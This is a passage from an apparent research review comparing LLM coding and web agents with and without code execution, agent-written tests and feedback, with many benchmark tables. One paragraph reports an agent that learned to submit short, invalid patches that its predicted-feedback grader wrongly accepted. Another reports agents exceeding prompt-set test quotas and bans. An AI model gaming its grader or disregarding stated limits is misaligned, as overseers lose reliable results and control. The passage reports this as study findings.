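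This is possible only if the model knows in advance what kind of answer each step will return. It also helps if the tools tolerate small mistakes. In the main experiments, a request for "employees" could still succeed if the field was named "employee_counts" in the database. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks of this kind, and think step-by-step action may still be better for exploration.

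In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied exploration more directly. Their agents had to collect a coin in a nine-room building, knowing which room contained it but not how the rooms connected. A cautious agent relied only on connections it had seen, so it moved into unexplored rooms and planned again. A bold agent guessed the missing connections, planned a full route to the coin, and replanned whenever the simulator rejected a move.

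With Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, the two strategies reached similar success rates. The cautious agents learned mostly by looking and made few failed moves, while the bold agents learned much of the layout from their mistakes. When the bold agents had no basis for their guesses, they made far more failed moves and saved few model calls. When their prompt included accurate statistics about which rooms were usually adjacent, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents, which never received the statistics.

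Mistakes did little harm in this test because a rejected move left the agent where it was, and the limit on attempts was high enough for a logical agent to find the coin even in the worst case. With fewer attempts, or with moves that could do damage, the bold strategy would probably look worse. The bold agents also treated the statistics almost as facts, and the experiment did not test what happens when the statistics are wrong.

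### Web tasks

Feedback is likely to matter on web tasks, because an agent can't know what a page contains until it opens it. The best WebArena score in the experiments by Oota and colleagues was 58.0%. They used mid-sized open models with a limit of 24 steps, so this may not be the best that current agents can do. On Mind2Web, a larger collection of web tasks, no method they tested completed more than 15% of tasks, and revising the plan changed the score by at most 3.3 points in either direction.

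*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) compares step-by-step action with advance planning on all 812 WebArena tasks. Shahnovsky and Dror knew of no web agent that strictly planned the whole task in advance, so they built one. They report that, with GPT-4o mini as the model for both, the step-by-step agent succeeded on 38.4% of tasks and the planner on 36.3%.

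Those totals can't be right if the paper's other results are. An overall success rate can't exceed the highest rate in any group, and the paper reports no rate above 13% for any of its five groups of websites. The totals are close to the sums of the five rates, which suggests an arithmetic error. A simple average would put both agents at about 8%. Either way, the experiment shows little difference between them.

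It is also weaker evidence about feedback than the labels suggest. The planner wrote its plan after seeing only the first page, but it then saw every new page before choosing its next action. The plan served as a reminder in the prompt, and the agent could depart from it. Oota and colleagues found that agents with this kind of reminder often do. They carried out the steps of their plan in order in 42% to 68% of WebArena runs, depending on the model, and in only 22% to 27% of ALFWorld runs.

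A true one-shot web agent would have to choose every click without seeing the pages that the clicks lead to. Neither study tested one. It would probably fail most tasks because it couldn't know which buttons exist, so a comparison with it would mainly measure the effect of missing input.

### When added feedback lowers success

More feedback can also make an agent worse. Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, had two small models steer an agent through simple grids to a target square. At every step, the prompt described the current state of the grid. The researchers then added more and more information about earlier steps. These are the success rates over 100 runs on an empty 16-by-16 grid, where each row includes everything in the rows above it:

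| Added to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Current state and task description only | 98% | 100% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 94% | 97% |
| How earlier actions changed the state | 64% | 82% |
| Reward for each action | 63% | 89% |
| Running total of rewards | 79% | 99% |
| The model's own summary of its strategy | 0% | 69% |

Adding a record of earlier actions lowered Llama's success rate by 30 percentage points. On a smaller 5-by-5 grid, adding the record lowered Qwen's success rate from 92% to 0%, and further feedback raised it to about 60%. An agent that moved at random reached the target in 44% of runs on that grid.

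The added information could not help much, because the grid is a Markov decision process, in which the current state is enough to determine the best next move. A history of earlier moves can reveal the rules of the environment, but on an empty grid the models could usually reach the target without it. The extra text could therefore distract the models much more than it could help them. The strategy summary hurt Llama the most, reducing its success rate to zero even without the other additions. This summary was not really feedback from the environment, since the model wrote it.

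A current frontier model is unlikely to fail on an empty grid because of a few extra lines of history. The result is still useful because it distinguishes seeing the current state, which every version of the agent could do, from receiving a longer history. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues similarly limited the history in the cooking simulator. They kept only the ReAct agent's previous thought and action in the prompt, because this worked better and cost less than keeping the whole history.

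### From retrieval to agents on SWE-bench

On repository tasks, the move from one-shot systems to agents happened within about a year. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested models on SWE-bench without an agent. A keyword search ranked the files by how well they matched the issue, and the best matches went into the prompt. The model wrote a patch in a single response. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

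Much of the difficulty was that the search often missed the relevant code. When the prompt instead contained the files that the reference patch edits, Claude 2 more than doubled its score, but still resolved only 4.8% of the tasks. This is a rough measure of the value of the missing input, because a programmer would also want to read the code that calls the faulty function, the existing tests and perhaps the documentation.

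*SWE-agent* (2024) replaced the search with a loop in which the model could find code, edit it and write tests to reproduce the problem. Its main idea was that agents need tools designed for them, much as people benefit from a good code editor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these tools as a small set of commands, such as those for opening a file or searching within it, that give the model fewer choices than an ordinary command line.

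With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.5% of the full benchmark, compared with 1.3% for the same model with retrieval. The researchers tested variations on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks:

| System, with GPT-4 Turbo | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Retrieval and a single response | 2.7% |
| Agent with an ordinary command line | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent without its edit command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent with the edit command but no error check | 15.0% |
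| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |

SWE-agent's error check is a simple example of feedback that corrects a mistake. After every edit to a Python file, a program called a linter checked the file for invalid syntax and some other faults, such as undefined variables (*SWE-bench Multimodal*, 2024). If it found one, SWE-agent undid the edit, showed the model the error and prompted it to try again.

The linter check added 3 points, or nine tasks, few enough that chance could account for some of the gain. The message may not explain all of it either, because the system also undid the faulty edit, which kept the file working. A linter reads code without running it, so this result doesn't measure what execution adds.

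### What the agent gained besides feedback

The 15-point difference between retrieval and the full SWE-agent reflects at least four changes. The agent could choose which files to read and follow leads from one file to the next. It had better editing tools and could run code. It also used far more computation, with a successful run costing about twelve times as much as a retrieval answer.

In the table, an agent with an ordinary command line scored 8.3 points higher than retrieval, and SWE-agent's special tools added another 7. Both agents could run code, so execution alone can't explain the 7-point difference between them. The 8.3-point gain still combines the effects of reading, execution and extra computation. A fair test of the effect of extra computation would have given the retrieval system about a dozen attempts per task and a way to choose among the patches.

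Agentless, which Xia and colleagues published later in 2024, showed how much a system could achieve without letting the model decide what to do next. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes it as a fixed sequence of localization, repair and validation. The model first sees an outline of the repository and narrows the problem down to files, then functions, then lines. It writes several alternative patches for those lines. The system then chooses a patch based on the results of the project's existing tests and new tests the model wrote to reproduce the issue.

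With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at about $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent resolved 18.3%. At the time, this was strong evidence that an open-ended loop was not worth its cost. In SWE-agent, GPT-4o had to make a long series of decisions and could choose wrongly at each one.

However, Agentless is not one-shot in the way the original retrieval baseline was. It reads the repository in stages, and the model's choices at one stage affect what it reads at the next. It also executes code but, as in blind resampling, the model doesn't use the results to revise a patch. Its lead over SWE-agent is therefore mainly evidence about whether to use a budget to write many patches and select one or to work on a single patch step by step.

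Both systems were also built before developers trained models extensively to work as agents, so the ranking may not hold for newer models. Even for 2024 models, neither score measures how much worse an agent would do if it kept its tools for reading and editing files but could not run code.

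## Coding agents with code execution switched off

In 2026, Lin and colleagues measured how much worse coding agents perform when they can read and edit files but can't run the project's code. They tested three agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks. Without execution, the two commercial agents' average resolution rate was 1.25 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### How often agents run tests

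Lin and colleagues found an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records covering four scaffolds and twelve models, but the number varied widely among them. GPT-5.2 averaged only 2.0 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold, while Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 18.7 in OpenHands. GPT-4 tested more early in a session, whereas most newer models tested more near the end.

Late test runs passed more often than early ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, the share that passed rose from 42% in the first third of a session to 72% in the last third. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents write better-targeted tests as they come to understand the problem. But the same rise would appear even if the agent had learned nothing from the test results, because a test that reproduces a bug should fail at first and pass once the agent has fixed the bug, however it worked out the fix.

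### Five levels of access

The controlled experiment used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, and the open-source agent OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The tasks were the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent attempted every task once at each of five levels of access, for 3,000 attempts.

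| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | The prompt forbids tests and project scripts, and the software the project depends on is missing |
| Quota of one | The prompt grants one point; a test run costs 1 and a script 0.3 |
| Quota of three | The same, with three points |
| Budget-guided | The agent may run anything, but the prompt asks it to keep the cost in mind |
| Unrestricted | The agent may run anything |

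The prompt asked agents to stay within the quotas, but nothing enforced them. Codex nearly complied, with about 1.2 attempted test runs per task under the quota of one. Claude Code attempted more than six, and OpenCode attempted eleven to thirteen. For those two agents, the quota results mostly reflect the change in the prompt's wording.

The resolve rates were:

| Agent and benchmark | Prohibited | Quota of one | Quota of three | Budget-guided | Unrestricted |
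|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

Codex did worse on Lite when it was allowed only one code execution than when it had either none or full access. Lin and colleagues suggest that a little feedback may not be enough for an agent to improve its patch. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation, since the drop was six tasks in a hundred on Lite and almost zero on Verified.

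OpenCode did best with a quota of one. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's small context window, which test output can fill until the agent fails to produce a patch. OpenCode did submit patches for more Lite tasks under the quota (74) than without it (50), but it also attempted more test runs (12.9 per task compared with 10.7), so fewer test runs can't explain the improvement. The mention of a budget may have prompted the model to start editing sooner.

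### Tokens and time

The savings from switching execution off depended heavily on the agent. The table gives averages per task, with input and output tokens added together.

| Agent and benchmark | Tokens, prohibited | Tokens, unrestricted | Seconds, prohibited | Seconds, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 69,000 | 158,000 | 531 | 1,028 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 63,000 | 167,000 | 573 | 1,234 |
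| Codex, Lite | 409,000 | 473,000 | 570 | 618 |
| Codex, Verified | 539,000 | 544,000 | 724 | 723 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 196,000 | 266,000 | 585 | 1,033 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 109,000 | 337,000 | 402 | 1,232 |

Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and 48% to 54% less time without execution. OpenCode used 26% to 68% fewer tokens and 43% to 67% less time. Codex used 14% fewer tokens on Lite and 1% fewer on Verified, and saved at most 8% of its time. Codex ran few tests even when execution was allowed, and without execution it still used at least six times as many tokens per task as Claude Code. Banning execution also means developers don't have to build a working test environment for every project, but these figures don't include that saving.

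### Tasks with different outcomes

Because every agent attempted the same tasks at every level, the researchers could compare the outcomes task by task. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks where the two conditions gave different results and tests whether those split evenly. The three agents produced 600 pairs of attempts, each with one attempt with execution and one without. Both attempts succeeded in 269 pairs and both failed in 278. In the other 53, the agent succeeded only with execution in 29 and only without it in 24. If execution made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time.

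Results were better with execution in 29 cases and worse in 24. Lin and colleagues ran each condition only once per task, and an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed, so we cannot tell how many of the 53 differences were due to execution.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two conditions are equal. The researchers also ran an equivalence test to see whether the data rule out a gap of more than 5 points in either direction. Of the six combinations of agent and benchmark, only Codex on Verified passed. Pooling the two commercial agents gives a tighter estimate. They solved 21 tasks only with execution and 16 only without it, out of 400. A rough calculation that treats the pairs as independent puts the effect of execution between a loss of 1.7 points and a gain of 4.2. That is good evidence against a large benefit on these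 tasks, but a gain of 2 or 3 points is well within the range.

### What the ban left in place

Claude Code did not fully obey the ban. It attempted about 0.8 test runs per task, although fewer than 0.4 per task returned a usable pass or fail. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified condition with test commands blocked in Claude Code's settings. Claude Code then resolved 63% of the tasks, compared with 67% with full access. The gap grew only from 3 points to 4, so the forbidden test runs had probably made little difference. Codex almost never attempted a forbidden run, so its results are the cleaner test of the prompt-based ban.

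An agent under the ban was still far from one-shot, because it could explore and edit the repository over many steps. It could even run small Python commands that didn't need the project. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between navigation and editing, which need only the files and a terminal, and running a project's tests, which also needs all the software the project depends on. The ban removed only the second kind of action, so the agent could still look for the problem but couldn't test whether its patch worked.

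The experiment therefore can't explain the large gap between retrieval systems and agents described in the previous section. It does suggest that, for strong recent models, most of an agent's advantage on these tasks comes from exploring the code and having many steps to think. The experiment didn't include a one-shot condition with the same models, which would have shown how large that advantage is.

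### Fixes the models may remember

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and a model that has memorised the official fix gains less from testing its own. Memorisation could therefore make execution look less useful than it is on unfamiliar code.

Lin and colleagues checked whether agents were reciting patches from memory by comparing each agent's patches with and without execution. They reasoned that an agent doing so would write the same patch both times. Identical patches made up 24% of the total for Claude Code, 1% for Codex and 14% for OpenCode. This rules out word-for-word recitation as the main explanation, but not partial memory, since a model can remember which function a project changed, and roughly how, and still write different code each time.

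OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives direct evidence of such memories. In its experiment, GPT-5 questioned three other models about every task in the benchmark, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given a task number and a fragment of the description, GPT-5.2 recalled the file, the method and the new condition in a fix to the web framework Django. In another case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes. A version of GPT-5.2 also powered Codex in the execution experiment.

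Lin and colleagues point to OpenCode as a safeguard against memorisation, because the training data for its model ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. That data could still include the tasks and their fixes, since OpenAI selected the Verified tasks in 2024 from a benchmark published in 2023, and the fixes had been on GitHub for even longer. OpenCode also solved so few tasks that it could hardly have shown a benefit from execution. A better test would use SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

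### Why running the code changed so little

Lin and colleagues offer two explanations: agents could usually find the faulty code by reading, and test results seldom helped them correct a wrong patch.

On tasks that they solved both with and without execution, the commercial agents edited at least one of the right files over 95% of the time in either condition. It is hard to fix a bug without editing the right file, so the tasks they failed both times are better evidence of whether execution helps agents find the right files. On those tasks, Claude Code edited a right file 86% of the time with execution and 85% without it, and Codex did so 91% and 89% of the time. On the tasks that it solved both ways, Claude Code ran code 164 times before its first edit, and only 80 of those runs gave any clue to where the bug was. Most of the others failed because of a problem with the environment or printed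 nothing useful.

The commercial agents made just one edit in 54% to 66% of attempts, depending on the agent and condition. A test run after that edit could confirm the patch but did not change it, though an earlier run may have shaped it. With full access, Claude Code changed its code after a test run on 67.5% of tasks and made a single edit on 54%, so many of those single edits must have come after a run. Codex changed its code after a run on 31% of tasks.

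Passing tests could also mislead the agents. Claude Code tested its patch on 80 of the tasks that it failed both with and without code execution, and on 65 of them (81%) at least one test run passed. Codex tested its patch on 52 such tasks and had at least one passing run on all of them. In these cases, the agent's tests missed whatever the official tests caught. The measure is generous because it counts sessions with one passing run and several failing ones. OpenCode often didn't test its patch at all, which is a more basic problem. It ran tests on only 90 of the 172 tasks that it failed both ways, and had a passing run on 10.

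Some of those failed patches may have been correct. OpenAI's audit, described in the first section, covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. An agent can't discover a requirement like that by running its own tests. Such tasks lower the measured benefit of execution because the agent fails them whether or not it can run code.

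To examine whether execution helps more with complex bugs, Lin and colleagues grouped the Verified tasks by the number of separate places in the code that the official fix changes. Claude Code's resolve rate was 6 to 8 points higher with execution when the fix changed one to three places. When the fix changed four or more, the rate was 46% without execution and 23% with it. The researchers reject the idea that execution helps more as bugs get more complex, based on these data, and suggest that test output may disrupt the broad reasoning that such fixes need. But the last group had only 13 tasks, and the difference in resolve rates amounts to three of them, so the question is still open.

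### Asking agents to write more or fewer tests

A less drastic experiment changes only how many tests an agent writes. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first examines six models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 created new test files on 83.6% of the tasks and resolved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 created them on 2.4% and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

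Such comparisons between models can't show what the tests contribute, so the researchers also changed the prompt. They told two models to write at least one new test file per task and two others to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks on which behaviour changed as asked | Resolved with original prompt, of 500 | Resolved with new prompt | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
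| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in resolved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. This is another sign of how much outcomes vary between runs.

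The two models told to stop writing tests solved 22 fewer tasks out of a combined 1,000, a drop of about 2 percentage points. The margin of error ranges from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and from a loss of 5.8 to a gain of 2.2 for DeepSeek. Chen, Peng and colleagues therefore say that their results do not establish that the prompts are equally effective. As with the ban on execution, the results are consistent with a small benefit from testing but not a large one.

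Agents could still execute code under the new prompts. An agent told to write no test files could still run the project's existing tests or check something with a one-line command. Some runs also used different scaffold versions or providers, so the prompt change may not be the only cause of the differences.

The contents of the test files suggest that agents use them to understand the code as well as to test it. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 5 assertions, which pass or fail, and 20 statements that print a value. The other four models with enough test files to analyse also wrote more print statements than assertions. A printed value shows what the program does, but the agent has to decide whether that is correct.

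### Predicting the output instead of running the code

An agent that can't run a program can try to reason about what the program would do, and agents do this even when they can run it. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found such reasoning in 67% of the 7,955 agent sessions they examined in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*. The resolve rate was 69.8% in sessions with it and 50.8% in those without. Some of that gap may reflect differences between scaffolds and models, but the association also held within each of the four scaffolds with enough data, though only barely in three of them.

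The DeskCheck scaffold makes the agent trace the code at each stage without running it, and then write tests. On 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, it raised the resolve rate by 6.3% to 10.5% over the two baseline agents, at an average extra cost of $0.14 per task. Tracing helped on a task where a new method had to raise an error when called from the parent process. A baseline agent spent 14 steps trying to set up a test with several processes, then gave up and submitted a faulty patch. DeskCheck started from the same patch, traced what it would do and corrected the faulty condition. DeskCheck also runs real tests at the end, so the result shows that prediction can add to execution, but not that it can replace it.

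The accuracy of these predictions depends on the length of the run. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, gave models 400 test cases drawn from 371 real programs and disabled all tools. For each case, the models had to predict the program's final output on a short run and on a long run of the same code, as well as the values of certain variables in the middle of a loop and just after it. In one case, the program keeps a running total as it reads a string of zeros and ones, which has 5 characters in the short run and 1,002 in the long one.

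| Model | Final output, short run | Final output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

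With enough reasoning, the best model was right about most short runs. On long runs of the same programs, its accuracy fell by 16 points and it got about a third of the variable values wrong. The long inputs also differ in other ways, such as the size of the numbers, so length may not explain the whole drop. One routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, was much harder. The best model answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and no answers were correct in the other settings.

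Training a model to predict program output more accurately doesn't necessarily make it a better coding agent. Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite an experiment with Meta's Code World Model in which training an 8-billion-parameter model on records of running programs raised its accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%.

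For work on a repository, predicting whether a patch would pass the tests matters more than predicting an exact output. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked agents to judge whether two patches for the same task would give the same test results. The agents could read the repository but not run its code. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 78.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt. A template that made it trace each test through the code before answering raised this to 88.8%, but took nearly three times as many steps.

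In one of these pairs, both patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year, and one called `format()`. With an ordinary prompt, the model treated this as Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. When given the template, it searched the file and found that Django defines its own `format()` there, which takes a date and crashes when given a number.

When the model compared 200 patches written by another agent with the official fix, its accuracy rose to 93.0%. Half of the patches were correct, so guessing would have scored 50%, and a simple measure of text similarity scored 73%. But the model had both the official fix and the new tests. An agent repairing a real bug has neither, and would probably predict its own results less accurately. In about half of its errors on the difficult pairs, the model missed a difference and judged a bad patch equivalent to a good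 one. It also made mistakes about outside libraries whose code it couldn't read.

Sun and colleagues let an agent search and edit as normal, but when it tried to run a program or a test, a language model predicted the output. The agent, which used the open model MiniMax-M2.1, resolved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with real execution and 55.2% to 60.2% with predicted output, depending on the predictor. The predictors had considerable help, because their prompts included the official fix, which the agent could not see.

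Models that predicted the final test verdict were right 74% to 77% of the time. Always predicting a pass would have been right about 55% of the time, the share of correct patches implied by the precision and recall that Sun and colleagues report. Unreliable verdicts are especially harmful in training. When the researchers trained an agent against a predictor that gave its verdict without reasoning first, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the predictor wrongly accepted.

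This agent scored 8 to 13 points lower with predicted feedback, while Claude Code and Codex scored at most 4 points lower with no feedback from project code. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agents and models differ and Sun and colleagues did not test their agent without any execution feedback. Still, false output is plausibly more harmful than missing output. An agent that can't run its tests has reason to read the code more carefully, whereas one that receives a convincing but wrong error message may change code that was already right.

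## The same agent given good tests, bad tests and no tests

A test that runs correctly can still mislead an agent, because whoever wrote it may have specified the wrong result. When an agent writes its own tests, their quality depends on how well it understands the task. In the ExecCritic experiments, Tao and colleagues used the same code-repair agent throughout and changed only the source of its test. The effect ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 8.2.

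### One agent writes the test, another writes the patch

ExecCritic divides the work between a test agent and an agent that writes the patch. The test agent reads the issue and the buggy code, then writes a test for the requested behaviour without seeing the patch. The surrounding software runs the test on the buggy code, where it has to fail, since a test that passes there can't detect the bug. The test agent gets up to five tries. The software keeps the first test that fails properly, and neither agent can change it afterwards.

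The repair agent works separately, exploring the code and writing a patch, and the software runs the frozen test on that patch. If the patch passes, the software submits it at once. If it fails, the repair agent gets the test's output, but not its source code, and can revise the patch up to five times. The agent can also submit a failing patch if it judges the test to be wrong. After the fifth revision, the software submits the latest version whatever the result. The submitted patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's hidden tests.

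In one Django task, an argument called `real_apps` had to be a set. The first patch added a check, which looked roughly like this:

```python
if real_apps:
    assert isinstance(real_apps, set)
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so the code skips the check and accepts the empty list. The frozen test supplied an empty list and required an error, so the patch failed. The repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None` so that the check also applies to an empty list. The new patch passed and the software submitted it.

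If the repair agent had written the test, it might have tried only a non-empty list. The first patch would have passed that test, and the agent would have concluded that the patch was correct.

The output of a failed test can also lead an agent to the right part of the code. In a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, a comma inside the type `dict(str, str)` garbled the description of a parameter. The agent's first patch changed an unrelated parser. The test output showed the garbled text next to the expected text, and over two revisions the agent moved its edits to the parser that had produced the garbled text.

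### Results with the repair agent held fixed

The repair agent used Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model. Tao and colleagues measured test quality by how often the test agent produced a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the official fix. The repair agent never saw these checks. The table gives the repair agent's results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the test | Tests that fail on the buggy code and pass on the fix | Tasks resolved |
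|---|---|---|
| No supplied test | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| Oracle tests | 100% by definition | 69.4% |

The agent resolved more tasks as the tests got better. With tests from the untrained Qwen model, it resolved about 20 fewer tasks than with no tests.

That loss must have come from correct patches that failed the test and that the agent then broke while trying to pass it. The 61.2% baseline is the score of the first patches, and the agent changes a first patch only if it fails the test. A wrong patch may pass a weak test, but this doesn't lower the score, because the agent would have submitted the same patch without the test. The agent also had to submit its last version even if an earlier one was better, which probably made the loss worse.

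GPT-5.6 also gained from tests that the same model had written in a separate session:

| Benchmark | No supplied test | GPT-5.6's tests | Oracle tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |

On Verified, the gain from the agent's own tests equals 23% of the tasks it had failed, and the gain from oracle tests equals 44%. On Pro, the same figures are 2% for its own tests and 31% for oracle tests.

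### Extra computation and the agent's own checks

The baseline agent stopped after its first patch. With a supplied test, the system also ran the test agent for up to 60 steps and could give the repair agent five more rounds of up to 40 steps each. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the computation used by the two setups. Revisions were usually short, averaging 13 extra steps in the 120 runs of the best system that needed them, but this excludes the computation used to write the test.

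The experiment also lacks a blind resampling condition, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the content of the test output.

Extra computation doesn't explain the differences between the test sources, though. The agent with the untrained Qwen model's tests had the same computation allowance and still did worse than the baseline. The evidence that test quality matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of any gain over the baseline. Small differences between sources are less certain, because each source wrote tests only once per task, and averaging over three repair runs doesn't show how much the results would vary with new tests.

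The baseline agent also had a command line and could write and run its own tests. The gain of about 4 points from GPT-5.6's independent tests was therefore in addition to any benefit from the execution feedback the agent already had.

### What oracle tests reveal

Oracle tests come from the suite that grades the final patch, so they can reveal requirements missing from the task description. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks and found 141 in which the main fault was a hidden test that required something the instructions never stated.

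In one of these tasks, the instructions were to use a directory's name if an application had no name of its own. Two agents did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample` because the official fix removes the `.app` ending. An agent that sees the expected value in an oracle test's output can easily correct this, but a test agent with only the instructions can't know that the ending should be removed.

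Tao and colleagues suggest another reason GPT-5.6's tests helped so little on Pro. Each generated test covers a single behaviour, but a correct patch for a typical Pro task must make three failing hidden tests pass, compared with one on Verified. Both explanations may be right, but missing requirements probably account for part of the 11.8-point gain from oracle tests.

After repairing or removing the faulty tasks, Dan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 resolved 95.5% of the remaining 642 tasks. Their agent used a different scaffold and a higher reasoning setting, so the repairs don't explain the whole rise from 61.6%. Feedback of any kind could add at most 4.5 points to a starting score of 95.5%.

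### Training both agents

Tao and colleagues then trained the two Qwen agents separately. They first trained the test agent to imitate 5,000 sessions of a stronger model, which raised its share of good tests from 22.2% to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. The agent got a positive reward only if its test failed on the buggy code and passed on the official fix, and a larger reward if the test also separated other correct patches from incorrect ones. The training used only Python. The agent did about as well on Rust (66.7%) but almost always failed on Java (2.4%).

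The repair agent was trained with an oracle test. It earned the highest reward for a correct first patch and a somewhat lower one for a correct revision. Together, the trained agents resolved 72.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 11.4 points more than the original repair agent without a test. Better first patches contributed 7.1 points of that gain and revisions the other 4.3, so most of it did not come from feedback during the repair.

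Practice in revising seemed to help the agent use its feedback. A version of the agent trained only on ordinary repair wrote first patches that were about as good (68.7%, compared with 68.3%), but it gained 1.6 points from revising with the same tests, instead of 4.3. The *RLEF* experiments on contest problems also suggest that practice in revising helps.

### The same blind spot in the patch and the test

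These gains seem to conflict with the experiment in which Lin and colleagues turned off execution and the commercial agents did almost as well. Both results make sense if an agent's own tests rarely catch what it overlooked. For example, an agent that hasn't thought of empty lists will neither handle them in its patch nor test for them. Turning off execution then only stops it from running a test that would have passed anyway. ExecCritic, however, adds a test written by an agent that has never seen the patch. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, and they used different models.

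An agent that misreads a task can easily repeat the mistake in its tests, because it often has to work out the expected values from the same reading. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that between 51.5% and 59.7% of the assertions in agents' test files, depending on the model, required an exact expected value. When a changed prompt made agents start or stop writing tests, the outcome of the task stayed the same 84% of the time.

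Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing the code first affects the tests a model writes. They collected programs with subtle faults that five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had written for short Python tasks. Each model then wrote tests either in a new session with only the task description or in a continued session where it appeared to have just written the faulty program. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

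The models detected about 25% of the faults with tests written from the description alone, and about 14% with tests written after seeing the faulty code. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explained the gap. In many cases, the tests written from the description reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others, yet they detected more faults. This suggests that, after seeing the code, the models often tested the faulty behaviour but expected the wrong result. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap.

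A separate session removes only part of the problem. Even without seeing the code, the models missed about three quarters of these faults, though the researchers had chosen ones that were hard to find. Two sessions can also misread the same issue in the same way, so Tao and colleagues don't claim that their two agents' errors are statistically independent.

### Debugging with noisy tests

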